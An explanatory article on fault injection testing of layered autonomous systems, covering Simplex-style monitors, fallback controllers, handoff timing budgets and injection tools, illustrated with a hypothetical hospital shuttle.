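# Fault injection testing of layered autonomous systems

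## What does disabling one layer test?

In fault injection, engineers deliberately introduce a fault into part of a system, or imitate the effect of one, and watch how the rest of the system responds. The practice goes back to the 1970s, when experimenters shorted connections on circuit boards. Engineers now also test driverless vehicles, aircraft, drones and robots this way, mostly in simulation, and they mainly study how the other parts respond rather than the broken part itself. Many of these machines consist of layers, which are parts with their own jobs, such as driving, checking or stopping safely, that can fail or take control separately from the others. When one layer fails, another should take over, and disabling a layer directly tests whether this happens.

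A hypothetical driverless shuttle carries eight passengers around a hospital campus at up to 20 km/h. Its primary layer, which is in control during normal operation, is a computer running learned software. The software recognises objects in camera images and lidar data (lidar measures distance with laser pulses), plans a path, and steers, accelerates and brakes. A second, smaller computer acts as the monitor, the layer that checks whether another layer's output is safe. In this shuttle, it checks that the primary layer's commands keep arriving and that the planned path is free of obstacles. The fallback layer is a simple controller that can only keep the shuttle in its lane and brake to a stop. Engineers call such an action a minimal risk manoeuvre, and they call a transfer of control between layers a handoff.

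### Why the shuttle has three layers

A single very good driving computer would be simpler than a layered system, but nobody knows how to verify one. Sha (2008) describes a similar problem in aviation in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*. A flight guidance system is too complex to reach more than Level C under the avionics software standard DO-178B, yet it sends commands to an autopilot at Level A, the most demanding level, and the flight control system as a whole must also reach Level A. Learned software widens this gap between the assurance a component can reach and the assurance the system needs. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) argue that a model's strong benchmark results do not establish that the system around it fails safely in unforeseen conditions.

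Layering works around the problem by separating what the system must do from what its owners would like it to do. The University of Illinois' *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of lecture slides, uses power steering as its example. Light steering is a performance goal, but safety only requires that the driver keep some control over the wheels when the power fails, and a mechanical backup is enough for that. Because the backup has only the safety requirement to meet, it can stay simple, which lets engineers check it far more thoroughly. On the campus, getting patients to the right entrance on time takes sophisticated perception, while stopping takes much less.

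### The Simplex architecture

The best-known version of this idea is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in the 2001 article *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. It has a capable but unverified controller, a simple, verified controller, and a decision rule that switches between them.

Sha's later paper explains the arrangement with a sorting problem. In it, a programmer has proved a slow sorting program correct but cannot prove anything about a fast one. The system runs the fast program with a time limit and lets it rearrange the items, but not add, delete or alter any. A short verified routine then checks whether the result is in order. If it is, the system uses it. If it isn't, or if time runs out first, the slow program sorts the items instead, so the output is correct whatever the fast program does.

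Driving commands can't be checked this way, because there is often no way to tell whether a steering command is correct. Sha's rule for control systems therefore uses an easier test. The system rejects any command that might put it in a state that the simple controller can't stabilise, and accepts all others without knowing whether they are correct.

The system must switch to the simple controller well before it reaches a dangerous state. Foo, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a slide summary of Sha's 2001 article of the same title, compares a late switch to stopping a car just before it hits a wall. Each operating limit, such as a maximum engine speed, is a flat boundary in the space of the system's possible states, and together these limits enclose a many-sided region of permitted states. Within that region, the designer computes an ellipsoid for the simple controller. If the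 system is inside the ellipsoid when the simple controller takes over, it stays inside and settles towards its target. The handoff should therefore happen at the ellipsoid's surface, while the system still has room to recover. Stopping distance is a crude version of this for the shuttle. If the shuttle needs five metres to stop, the fallback layer must have control while more than five metres remain.

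Airliners use similar arrangements. Sha cites the Boeing 777, which had a new, elaborate normal controller and a secondary controller that used control laws from the older 747. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay within the range of conditions that the secondary controller can stabilise. SKYbrary's *Flight Control Laws* describes how Airbus aircraft from the A320 to the A380 have Normal, Alternate and Direct Laws, with a mechanical backup beneath them.

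The main alternative is voting, in which three channels compute the same output and the system follows the majority. *Top-Level Design Drivers/Requirements*, an account of the avionics on NASA's Space Shuttle, explains that comparison needs at least three channels to identify a faulty one, and a fourth to cope with a second failure in the same area. Voting suits hardware that breaks at random. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, call it standard practice but add that identical copies do not protect against a design error, since all three would make the same mistake.

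### Fault, error, failure

Dependability engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures, although everyday English uses the words interchangeably. The distinction matters for deciding what a test has broken. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) provides the standard definitions. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the cause of the error.

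In the shuttle, the fault might be a programming mistake in the object recogniser. It lies dormant until a white van parks against a white wall and the mistake causes the primary layer to leave the van off its internal list of obstacles. This omission is the error, and it becomes a failure when the primary layer sends out a path that runs through the van.

At that moment the primary layer has failed but the shuttle has not. Avižienis and colleagues describe this as a chain, in which a component's failure acts as a fault in the larger system that contains it. The monitor and the fallback layer exist to keep the primary layer's failure from becoming a failure of the shuttle, so a test of layered control needs to check whether they do. It may not matter much for this test whether the van went missing because of a bug, a dirty lens or bad training data, since the other layers have to deal with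 the resulting bad path.

How the layer fails matters a good deal, though. In a silent failure, it stops producing output, as when a shuttle's driving computer loses power and stops sending commands. The shuttle's monitor can easily detect this because the expected messages no longer arrive. In an erratic failure, the layer keeps producing output, but the output is wrong. (Avižienis and colleagues use "erratic" more narrowly, for output wrong in both content and timing.) If the driving computer sends punctual, well-formed commands to drive into a van, a monitor that only counts messages will accept them all. Cutting power to the primary layer is the easiest injection to perform and probably the easiest failure to catch, so a shuttle that passes that test may still be unable to handle an erratic failure.

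### One run, step by step

A basic test starts with a fault-free run, which many papers call the golden run. In the simulator, the shuttle approaches a parked van at 20 km/h, slows, steers round it and continues to the next stop. The engineer then restarts the scenario with the same settings and disables the primary layer at a chosen moment, say thirty metres before the van. She checks whether the monitor reports a failure, whether the fallback layer's commands replace the primary layer's at the steering and brakes, and whether the shuttle comes to rest somewhere acceptable. Finally, she compares the two runs, because if the shuttle also made an emergency stop in the fault-free run, the injected fault does not explain the stop. A planned set of such runs, with stated faults, scenarios and measures, is called a campaign.

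A 1995 report by Sha and his co-authors describes a demonstration in which a computer balanced an inverted pendulum, a rod that falls over unless the controller keeps correcting it. Audience members could rewrite the control software while it ran and add any bugs they liked. According to the report, their changes could improve the control but not degrade it. Foo's slides describe a later web version at Illinois that let remote users submit faulty software and watch the system take back control before the pendulum fell.

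Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, ran a modern equivalent with a car in the driving simulator CARLA. The primary layer was a learned driving model, and a separate safety layer checked lidar data for obstacles using a method with provable detection limits. To make the model miss an obstacle, the researchers recorded its actions on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle in the lane. This is an erratic failure because the commands continued but were wrong for the road ahead. The car collided in all ten runs without a safety layer, but with one it braked and never collided. Each run ended once the car had stopped, so it never finished the route.

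Unlike the comparison with the van, theirs tests protected and unprotected cars under the same fault. It shows that the fault was dangerous and that the safety layer caused the difference in outcomes. It does not show how the learned model would have handled the same obstacle without the replayed commands, which would require a fault-free run with the obstacle still in place. A careful campaign would include both comparisons.

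### Three questions with separate answers

Disabling one layer tests whether the system detects the failure, whether another layer takes control, and whether the outcome is safe. All three hold in a good run, but one can hold without the next.

Suppose the monitor promptly reports that the primary layer has gone silent, but the fallback computer never finished starting up, so nothing takes control and the shuttle keeps moving. Or suppose the fallback layer takes control and brakes as hard as it can, but the van is four metres away and the shuttle needs five to stop. The shuttle hits the van even though detection and the handoff both worked. Even a stop without a collision can be a bad outcome if it leaves the shuttle blocking the ambulance entrance.

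A run can also end without a collision even though both layers failed. For example, the primary layer and the monitor may both fail to detect the van, but its driver pulls away just in time. A tester who counts only collisions would score this run as a success. A useful record therefore includes which layer held control at each moment as well as how the trip ended.

A handoff triggered while the primary layer is behaving safely is a false takeover, and frequent false takeovers can keep a shuttle from reaching its destination. In a second experiment, Bansal and colleagues put the overlooked obstacle in a neighbouring lane, where it posed no direct danger. The unprotected car drove past it and finished all ten runs. With the earlier safety design, which had no information about lanes, the car finished only one run in ten because the safety layer kept braking for the obstacle. Letting the safety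 layer use the learned model's lane markings raised that to seven. No car collided in any of these runs, so a collision count alone would not separate the three designs.

### The dead fallback

Ordinary driving uses the primary layer constantly and the fallback layer hardly at all. Suppose a mechanic servicing the shuttle in March knocks loose the cable that carries the fallback layer's brake commands. The shuttle drives normally through April and May, and its log shows no handoffs, just as a healthy shuttle's would. Each uneventful kilometre adds evidence that the primary layer works but doesn't test the cable, which is first tested when the primary layer fails with passengers on board.

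Avižienis and colleagues would call the loose cable a dormant fault, one that only a particular situation activates. They also warn that masking, in which redundancy routinely compensates for errors, can hide a gradual and eventually fatal loss of the protection itself. In a voting system with three channels, for example, a passenger could not feel the loss of one. If the system does not report that loss, the next failure can leave the two remaining channels in disagreement, with no majority to decide between them.

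The Illinois slides allow a rough estimate of what is at stake. They model reliability, the probability of running for a time $t$ without failure, as $R(t) = e^{-t/T}$, where $T$ is the mean time to failure. A component with a mean of ten years has about a 22 per cent chance of lasting fifteen. Now add a backup a tenth as complex, which on the slides' assumptions has a mean of a hundred years and an 86 per cent chance of lasting fifteen. If either one is enough to keep the system working, the combined figure is

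$$1 - (1 - 0.22)(1 - 0.86) \approx 0.89.$$

That is a large gain for a small addition, but the calculation is correct only if the backup is connected and the switch to it always works. If the cable has been loose from the start, the figure is still 22 per cent, not the 89 per cent the owner believes it to be.

Start-up checks help, and Avižienis and colleagues list the checking of spares among the routines that a system can run at power-up or during operation. But a check covers only the parts it exercises. If it confirms that the fallback computer answers a message but does not move the brakes, it will miss the shuttle's loose cable every time. Disabling the primary layer in a test forces the whole path into use, from the monitor's decision to the pressure on the brake discs, provided that the test uses the real path rather than a simulation in which every cable is connected.

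The fallback layer is also worth disabling while the primary layer is healthy. No other layer has to take over, so the shuttle will probably drive normally. The test checks whether the shuttle reports that it has lost its fallback, and perhaps whether it refuses to leave the depot without it. Tests of layered systems can easily omit this case. The safety proof for the earlier design that Bansal and colleagues build on assumes that the safety layer never produces a fault, and their experiments assume working sensors. Those assumptions are reasonable for isolating one mechanism, but a loose cable violates the first one without any visible sign.

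## How does one layer notice a failure and take over in time?

A handoff starts when the monitor detects evidence that the primary layer has failed. The monitor then determines whether the evidence justifies a takeover. If it does, a switch gives the fallback layer control of the steering and brakes. The fallback layer usually performs a minimal risk manoeuvre, and a separate rule determines whether the primary layer may regain control. Each step takes time, during which the vehicle keeps moving.

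*Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (Schmid, Schraufstetter et al., 2021) describes how BMW built this kind of takeover into a system it was already testing on roads. The car has a main channel and a fallback channel, each with its own sensors, computers, brakes and steering. Only the main channel can power the wheels, because a car that loses propulsion can still stop safely.

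In the BMW design, the control units share the decision to switch channels. Each unit runs a small program that is initialising, ready, active or passive. In normal driving, the main channel's programs are active and the fallback channel's programs are ready. When a unit fails, its program goes passive, and the programs on the other units shut out the failed channel and activate the fallback. They do the same if they stop receiving a unit's signal. The car then has to slow down.

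Before overriding an unsafe plan, the safety layer can ask the primary layer for a new one. In the design by Bansal and colleagues, the safety layer sends the constraint that the plan violates, such as the position of an obstacle, and brakes only if the new plan is unsafe too. In tests in the planning simulator nuPlan, the car finished 29 of 39 runs past an obstacle that it had originally missed. The request helped when the planner began to change lanes before the car reached the zone where the safety layer would brake.

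### Missed heartbeats

The simplest detection method is a heartbeat, a message that a layer sends at regular intervals to show that it is running. The monitor needs its own clock, because a program that acts only when a message arrives can't react when none comes. *Maxwait* (2026) describes a solution for an emergency braking program that combines lidar and radar. A local timer triggers the check whether or not the sensor data has arrived, so the program notices missing data within a fixed time. This works even if the whole network fails, as long as the computer running the check still works.

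The designer chooses the detection time. If the shuttle's driving computer sends a heartbeat every 50 ms and the monitor reports a failure after three missing messages, detection takes about 150 ms. Waiting for only one missing message would be faster, but then a single lost message could stop the shuttle.

Heartbeats don't detect erratic failures. For example, the driving computer may keep sending heartbeats on schedule while its planner uses a camera image that froze two seconds ago.

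### Plausibility checks

In a plausibility check, the monitor examines the primary layer's output. It might reject a position that jumps thirty metres between two readings, or a path that runs through a cluster of lidar points.

The second check can be no more reliable than the monitor's own obstacle detection. The lidar detector that Bansal and colleagues use is guaranteed to detect an obstacle at distance $x$ if the obstacle is at least $kx + b$ tall, where $k$ and $b$ depend on the sensor and the algorithm. A distant obstacle therefore has to be taller than a near one to be covered. This limits the car's speed, because a faster car needs to detect obstacles from further away. The guarantee also assumes that obstacles stand still or move away from the car. In their simulations, the lidar delivered two scans per second, so an obstacle could go undetected for up to half a second before the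 next scan arrived.

A single odd reading is rarely enough to identify a fault. Spotorno, Fröhlich and Campos (2026), in *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale*, note that a faulty sensor, an outside disturbance and an error in the monitor's own model can all produce the same mismatch between prediction and observation. They therefore propose a monitor that also tracks how long the mismatch lasts and how uncertain the system is about which of its models applies. This is sensible, but waiting to see whether a mismatch persists uses time that the fallback layer may need for braking.

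Plausibility checks miss output that is wrong but reasonable, such as a smooth, well-formed path into a lane closed for roadworks. Zheng and colleagues recommend that learned components report when their output is unknown or degraded. This would help with a blurred image, but not with the white van against the white wall if the recogniser classifies the whole scene as wall with high confidence.

### Comparing channels

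A monitor can also compare two runs of the same computation. *Envisioning a Safety Island to Enable HPC Devices in Safety-Critical Domains* (2023) describes a common version for processors, in which two identical cores run the same software, one slightly behind the other. A disturbance that hits both cores at once affects them at different points in the program, so any resulting errors are likely to differ and be detected by the comparison. Identifying the faulty core still requires a third channel and a vote.

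Using different software in each channel reduces the risk of a shared design error, but two good planners can disagree. One may pass a parked van while the other waits behind it, and both plans may be safe. A check that compares the channels' plans therefore has to tolerate some disagreement, which means it can also miss a real error.

### The safety envelope

The methods so far all check for signs that the primary layer has gone wrong. A monitor that uses a safety envelope doesn't need to diagnose anything. The envelope is a boundary, like the Simplex ellipsoid, around the states from which the fallback layer can still recover.

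In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) built such an envelope for a small wheeled robot that had to stay within one metre of a planned path, as a delivery robot on a pavement might. They described the robot's state by its sideways distance from the path and the error in its heading, and divided the possible states into cells. For each cell, they calculated whether a simple path-following controller starting there would keep the robot within the metre and bring it back close to the path. The cells that passed form the envelope. These calculations took about 100 minutes per controller on a laptop, but the researchers did them in advance.

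The envelope depends on the road ahead, because a robot that has drifted left can recover more easily on some bends than on others. At run time, the robot estimates the range of curvatures ahead and uses only the cells that passed for every curvature in that range. It then predicts where the primary layer's command will take it. If the predicted state is inside the envelope, the robot carries out the command. Otherwise, the fallback controller takes over. On the physical robot, this check took 0.028 ms on average in a 50 ms control cycle.

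An envelope can catch an erratic failure whatever its cause, but only if the failure affects the variables that define the envelope. This envelope is defined by the robot's position and heading relative to its path, so a robot that is exactly on the path and pointing the right way is at the envelope's centre even if a van is parked in front of it.

### How long the system has

The road-vehicle safety standard ISO 26262 expresses the deadline for a handoff as a sum. As *Centralization potential of automotive E/E architectures* (2024) sets out, the time to detect a fault plus the time to react must be less than the fault-tolerant time interval:

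$$t_{\text{detection}} + t_{\text{reaction}} < t_{\text{fault-tolerant}}$$

The interval on the right runs from the fault to the hazardous event that would follow if no safety mechanism acted. *Correct and Control Complex IoT Systems* (2020), which adapts these terms from the standard, defines the reaction time as ending when the system reaches a controlled state. For the BMW system, Schmid and colleagues list a 200 ms interval for activating a working fallback.

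Engineers can measure the fault-tolerant time interval by fault injection. Juez Uriagereka, Lattarulo and colleagues, in *Fault Injection method for Safety and Controllability Evaluation of Automated Driving*, simulated a small urban vehicle turning at a city intersection at up to 45 km/h. They injected faults of different lengths and checked whether the vehicle strayed more than 0.655 m from its intended line or its steering reached its limit. The 0.655 m is the space left on each side of a 1.19 m wide vehicle in a 2.5 m wide lane. The vehicle could tolerate a permanent failure of its satellite positioning for 177 ms. For other faults in the positioning and steering signals, the researchers report intervals of about 625 and 645 ms. The interval therefore depends on the fault and the situation, and a figure measured at a city intersection would not apply on a motorway.

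ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), a guideline to the standard, covers hazards from malfunctioning electronics but excludes the systems' nominal performance. It may therefore not cover an object recogniser that works as designed but was never trained on this type of van. The timing calculation still applies, because the van is just as close whether or not the recogniser has malfunctioned.

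### Seventy metres

Suppose that the hospital opens a second site and runs a faster version of the shuttle between the two, on a main road, at 25 m/s (90 km/h). The shuttle brakes at 6 m/s². Its primary layer fails when a stationary obstacle is 70 m ahead. If $v$ is the speed, $a$ the deceleration and $t$ the total delay before the brakes act, the stopping distance is

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

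The second term is the braking distance, which is about 52 m here. The first depends on how the layer failed.

| | Silent failure | Erratic failure |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 150 ms | 1,000 ms |
| Switching | 50 ms | 50 ms |
| Delay before braking starts | 200 ms | 200 ms |
| Distance covered before braking | 10 m | 31 m |
| Braking distance | 52 m | 52 m |
| Total | 62 m | 83 m |

After the silent failure, the shuttle stops about 8 m short of the obstacle. In the erratic failure, the driving computer holds the speed steady and keeps sending heartbeats while its path runs through the obstacle. The monitor needs one second of conflicting lidar data before it acts, and the shuttle hits the obstacle at about 46 km/h.

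The brakes, the switch and the fallback layer are the same in both columns, and only the detection time differs. Switching off the driving computer tests only the left-hand column, so a clean stop in that test would provide no evidence about the one second the monitor needs to detect a failure when the heartbeat continues.

The same numbers give the deadline, which is the last moment at which full braking can still stop the shuttle before the obstacle. The shuttle has 70 m and needs 52 m to brake, so it can travel 18 m before braking. That takes about 0.72 s, compared with the 2.8 s an unbraked shuttle would take to reach the obstacle. Switching and brake delay use 0.25 s of the 0.72 s, leaving about 0.47 s for detection.

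If the monitor's one-second delay comes from waiting for ten conflicting lidar readings, 100 ms apart, the designer could reduce the requirement to four. The shuttle would then stop after about 68 m, just short of the obstacle. But four bad readings, perhaps from steam over a drain, would also be enough to make a shuttle with no fault brake hard on a main road.

### Switching early and switching late

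An envelope involves the same trade-off. If the monitor can see the obstacle, the shuttle's envelope ends 58 m from it, which is the braking distance plus the distance covered during switching and brake delay. On a wet road, where the shuttle might brake at only 4 m/s², the envelope ends at 84 m. Always using 84 m protects passengers in the rain, but on dry days the fallback layer will sometimes brake for obstacles that the primary layer would have steered round. With 58 m, the fallback layer takes over too late whenever the road is wet.

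Jäger and colleagues tested this trade-off with an erratic failure, reversing the primary controller's turning commands so that the robot steered away from the path. They varied how far ahead the monitor predicted the robot's position. Predicting further ahead makes the monitor switch earlier.

In a simulation that used the same equations as the envelope, looking one control cycle (50 ms) ahead kept the robot within the one-metre limit, with a largest deviation from its path of 0.982 m over 4,000 runs. In a more realistic simulator that added wheel slip and sensor noise, 250 ms was too short, but 500 ms kept the robot within the limit. On the physical robot, looking 50 ms ahead let it stray as far as 11.4 m. At 500 ms it mostly stayed within the limit, but exceeded it in 3 of 43 takeovers when two fallback controllers shared the work. Only 750 ms kept it within the limit throughout, with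 a largest deviation of 0.68 m. The proof behind the envelope held for the equations, but the researchers had to find the margin for the physical robot by trial.

Runs with an injected fault expose late switching well but reveal much less about early switching, because the primary layer has failed and most takeovers are justified. Testing for early switching requires fault-free runs. The closest example in this work is three drives on an urban test track under a learned controller, with a look-ahead of 600 ms and no reversed commands. The fallback took over about once per drive, for around a second at most, and the robot stayed within 0.42 m of its path. That count leaves out takeovers at the start and end of the route, which the researchers attribute to discontinuities there. On a circular track, a jump in the replanned path also caused a false takeover that lasted a single control cycle,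 which a standing passenger might notice.

A fallback layer that can recover from more states eases the trade-off, because the monitor can wait longer before switching. The robot had two fallback controllers, a slow one that could recover from a wider range of states and a faster one that could return it to the path sooner. In simulation, having both available raised the average deviation at the moment of switching only slightly, from 0.41 m with the slow controller alone to 0.44 m. On the physical robot, the violations at 500 ms happened when control passed directly to the faster controller.

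Switching to a fallback whenever in doubt is also an unsafe default, because a false takeover on a motorway can put a slowing car in front of fast traffic. In the BMW system, Schmid and colleagues assign ASIL D, the standard's most demanding integrity level, both to never deactivating the automation falsely and to activating a fallback after a failure.

### Handing control back

If the same boundary decides when the fallback layer takes over and when it gives control back, control of a vehicle near that boundary can switch between layers many times a second, which engineers call chattering. Jäger and colleagues describe the same problem in safety filters, which adjust individual commands instead of replacing the controller, and note that it causes excessive wear in the actuators, the parts that move the wheels and brakes. In the shuttle, passengers would feel the brakes repeatedly grab and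 release.

Blending the two layers' commands would avoid abrupt switches, but the blend can be worse than either command. If the primary layer steers left round a van and the fallback layer steers right, averaging their commands sends the vehicle straight into it. Spotorno and colleagues accept blending only where the mixtures make physical sense and share a set of safe outputs.

The usual remedy is hysteresis, which means setting a stricter condition for returning control than for taking it. In the robot's rule, the primary layer gets control back only when

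$$V(x) \le \alpha c,$$

where $V(x)$ is a weighted measure of how far the state $x$ is from perfect tracking, $c$ is its value at the edge of a small inner region where the fallback controller reliably converges, and $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1. A lower $\alpha$ makes the robot come closer to the path before the primary layer resumes. Values of 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 made no systematic difference in the simulator. The researchers' explanation is that the inner region already lies well within the takeover boundary, so there was a gap between the two conditions even without $\alpha$. A designer could instead require the fallback layer to keep control for a minimum time, but then a vehicle that recovers quickly has to wait for no reason.

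Either rule can return control to a layer that is still broken. The robot's return to the path doesn't show that the primary controller has recovered. If the steering commands are still reversed, the robot will keep leaving the path and the fallback will keep retrieving it. This may be acceptable for a parcel robot on a quiet pavement. For the shuttle, a more cautious rule would prevent the primary layer from resuming control after a stop until the driving computer has passed a self-test and a technician has looked at the log.

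### A human as the next layer

Some systems hand control to a person, who acts as a fallback layer with a slow and variable reaction time. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a systematic review, follows the standard ISO 21959 in defining takeover time as the time from the start of the takeover request to the start of manual driving. In that time, a driver who was watching a video has to put it aside, work out what is happening on the road and take the controls. The definition excludes the time the monitor takes to detect the failure. The review also finds that researchers use the terms inconsistently, with some studies using "takeover time" for what others call "takeover reaction time".

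Much of the evidence comes from driving simulators. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) concludes from that work that takeover time depends strongly on conditions and that takeover time alone does not show whether a takeover was safe. A driver who has not yet understood the situation can grab the wheel quickly and steer the wrong way.

The 2026 study itself covers ordinary road driving with assistance systems that steer and control speed while the driver supervises. Many of these drivers took over on their own initiative, so their responses could not be timed from a takeover request. The study measures how long before the logged disengagement the driver first acted. This is not interchangeable with the simulator measurement of response time to an alarm, because on the road the driver may have noticed the problem before the car gave any warning.

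The shuttle's stopping distance depends on whether a computer or a person takes over. Suppose a safety driver replaces the fallback layer and the monitor sounds an alarm 150 ms after a silent failure. The shuttle needs about 131 m to stop if the driver takes three seconds to start braking, and about 256 m if he takes eight. To stop within 70 m, he would have to start braking within 0.57 s of the alarm.

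The BMW design does not depend on such a fast response. The fallback channel takes over first, within the 200 ms, and the car then asks the driver to take control. If the driver doesn't respond within a certain time, the car performs an emergency manoeuvre such as slowing down. Tests should include a driver who never responds and one who grabs the wheel just after the car begins to brake, when the car may be receiving commands from both the driver and the fallback layer.

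## How are failures put into a chosen layer, and which ones?

A tester who wants to see the fallback layer take over can plan a campaign around four sets of decisions, which Jean Arlat and colleagues laid out in a 1990 paper on fault injection. The faults are what the tester injects. The activations are the conditions in which the system runs, which influence whether a fault has any effect. The readouts are the observations from each run, and the measures are the figures the tester calculates from many runs.

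In an early campaign that fits this scheme, Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (*AVFI*, 2018) injected faults into a simulated car. A single neural network drove the car through a virtual town using images from one camera. The table compares their campaign with one for the hospital shuttle.

| | Shuttle | Camera-driven car |
|---|---|---|
| Faults | The driving computer loses power, or sends its path 500 ms late | Altered images, corrupted commands, late or lost outputs, noise in the network's weights |
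| Activations | A parked van ahead, at 10 and 20 km/h, on dry and wet roads | Trips between set points in the town |
| Readouts | Times of heartbeats, the monitor's reports, the layer in control, the shuttle's position | Traffic violations, collisions, completed trips |
| Measures | Share of failures detected, delay before the handoff, share of runs ending in a safe stop | Share of trips completed, violations and accidents per kilometre, time from injection to violation |

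The measures on the right suit only a car with a single driving layer, because they would not reveal a handoff.

### Where the fault goes in

The simplest way to inject a failure is to stop a program or cut the power to a computer. Both cause a silent failure, but the monitor may detect one sooner than the other. When an operating system ends a program, it usually closes the program's network connections, which can alert the monitor at once. A power cut doesn't close them, so the shuttle's monitor has to wait for three missing heartbeats. A campaign that only ends programs may therefore record shorter detection times than a real power failure would produce.

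Testers get finer control by interfering with the messages between layers. Dropping the driving computer's heartbeats tests the monitor's time limit while the computer keeps working. Delaying its path messages tests whether the receiving layer checks their age. When Jha and colleagues held back the neural network's commands for 30 frames, or two seconds, the car committed many more traffic violations per kilometre.

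Corrupting a message takes more care, because many vehicle networks add a checksum, a number computed from the contents that lets the receiver detect damage. If the tester changes the path before the sender adds the checksum, the checksum matches and the wrong path reaches the monitor's plausibility checks. A later change makes the receiver discard the message, so the test only repeats the dropped-message case. A replayed message also has a valid checksum, so the receiver needs a sequence number, a time stamp or an independent view of the road to detect it.

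Abboush, Hatahet and Rausch (2025), in *LLMs-Powered Real-Time Fault Injection*, list eight ways to corrupt a sensor signal. If $h(t)$ is the healthy signal and $f(t)$ the faulty one, four of them are:

- gain: $f(t) = g \cdot h(t)$
- offset: $f(t) = h(t) + b$
- stuck value: $f(t) = b$
- delay: $f(t) = h(t - \tau)$

The other faults are noise, lost packets, drift and spikes. Suppose the shuttle's speed sensor sticks at 12 km/h. A check on the permitted range accepts every reading, and the fault shows only when the shuttle brakes and the reading stays the same. A spike to 200 km/h would fail the range check immediately. A tester who injects only spikes could conclude that the monitor handles speed sensor faults well, even though it might miss a stuck sensor.

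Altering sensor data also tests the primary layer's own perception. The tester might blur the camera images or shift the lidar points sideways, then check whether the object recogniser still identifies objects correctly. The point where the tester alters the data determines which layers it affects. If the shuttle's monitor and driving computer share a lidar, altering the data at the sensor affects both, while altering it at the driving computer's input leaves the monitor with correct data.

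The tester can also overwrite the primary layer's decision, as Jäger and colleagues did when they reversed their robot's turning commands. This is the most direct way to test how the other layers handle an erratic failure, because the tester doesn't have to find a fault that causes one. The tester must change the command before the monitor checks it. If the tester changes it between the monitor and the brakes, the monitor never receives the wrong value.

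Finally, the tester can leave the primary layer working and send a false report that it has failed. Autoware, an open-source driving system, has a fault injection module that does this in simulation by turning fault events into diagnostic messages. This is an easy, repeatable way to test whether a failure report leads to a handoff and a safe stop. But the test skips detection, so it covers only the response and makes the system look faster than it is. In the main-road example, the shuttle would stop about 58 m after a false report, compared with 83 m after the erratic failure.

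### Tools and the standard

Some autopilots have fault injection built in. *Failure injection*, part of the documentation for the open-source drone autopilot PX4, describes a command that takes the name of a component, such as the GPS receiver, a motor, the battery or the obstacle avoidance system, and a type of failure. The type "off" stops the component's output, "stuck" holds the output constant and "ok" restores normal operation.

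With this command, a tester can cut the pilot's radio signal without switching off the handset, then restore it to see how the drone handles the return of control. The PX4 documentation also describes how to stop a motor in mid-flight without notifying the rest of the software, which keeps assigning thrust to it. The software still has to detect this failure, unlike one injected through a false diagnostic report.

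PX4's failure injection command is off by default. In version 1.12, according to PX4's *System Failure Injection*, it worked only in simulation, and many requests returned an "unsupported" message. Current PX4 software also accepts it on real hardware.

Similar tools exist for ROS 2, a framework in which a robot's programs exchange messages. *ROS 2 Fault Injection*, one developer's open tool, can delay or drop position and lidar data or add bias and noise to them. The tester describes the faults in a scenario file so that others can repeat the run. According to its documentation, the tool also publishes a message whenever a fault starts or changes and whenever an expected outcome passes or fails. In a layered test, the tester needs this record of when the fault began to calculate how long detection took.

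Abboush and colleagues report that Part 4 of ISO 26262 recommends fault injection during system integration and testing for road vehicles. The engineer has to specify each fault's type, location and time. They also report that engineers in practice inject faults either at random or exhaustively, depending on their expertise. A campaign that follows the recommendation may therefore still miss faults that matter.

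### Model, software or hardware in the loop

Testers can inject the same fault at different stages of development. In model-in-the-loop testing, the vehicle and its control logic are both models, so testing can start before the final software exists. The *Sabotage* paper, which presents a simulation framework for this stage, describes fault injection as a mature technique that engineers still seldom use so early. Yet a result such as the 177 ms tolerance that Juez Uriagereka and colleagues found in simulation is most useful at this stage, because the designer can still change the layers to meet it.

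In software-in-the-loop testing, the real control software runs on an ordinary computer connected to a simulator. This can expose programming mistakes that a model would leave out, but the timing may be unrealistic. *Experimental Resilience Assessment of An Open-Source Driving Agent* (Rubaiyat, Qin and Alemzadeh, 2018) used a simulator that normally needed about 35 seconds for 30 seconds of driving. It had to be slowed down to match the image processing, and each experiment took about four and a half minutes. If the shuttle's monitor ran in such a simulation and measured its 150 ms limit with the computer's own clock, it would report a failure even though every heartbeat arrived on schedule in simulated time.

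Hardware-in-the-loop testing uses a real control unit and simulates the rest of the vehicle in real time. Abboush and colleagues used a rig with a physical steering wheel and pedals, and a real CAN bus, the network that links a car's control units. They alter signals on the bus during a run without modifying the system under test. A rig like this can reveal a control unit that starts too slowly or a bus that becomes overloaded during a handoff. Testing is slow because a five-minute drive always takes five minutes, so it makes sense to search widely in software and repeat the most revealing runs on hardware.

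### Too many combinations

Suppose the shuttle's testers consider three layers, eight fault types, ten injection times and twenty scenarios. That makes

$$3 \times 8 \times 10 \times 20 = 4{,}800$$

runs. At five minutes each, one simulator would need almost 17 days. If the testers also want every pair of faults, the 24 combinations of layer and fault type form 276 pairs and require another 55,200 runs. Those would take more than six months, even if both faults in a pair always started together. The count also ignores how large each fault is and how long it lasts.

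Random sampling is the simplest way to reduce the number of runs. It also lets the tester estimate how often faults from a known list cause harm, because the sample represents the whole list. But if only one fault in a thousand is dangerous, a sample of a few hundred will probably include none of the dangerous ones.

### Guidance from hazard analysis

In 2018, Rubaiyat and colleagues tried to choose better injection times when testing openpilot, open-source driver assistance software that keeps a car in its lane and at a safe distance from the car ahead. They used hazard analysis to work out which commands would be dangerous in which situations. For example, accelerating is dangerous when the car is catching up with the one ahead and the gap is already shorter than two to three seconds. They then programmed each fault to start when the car entered one of these situations.

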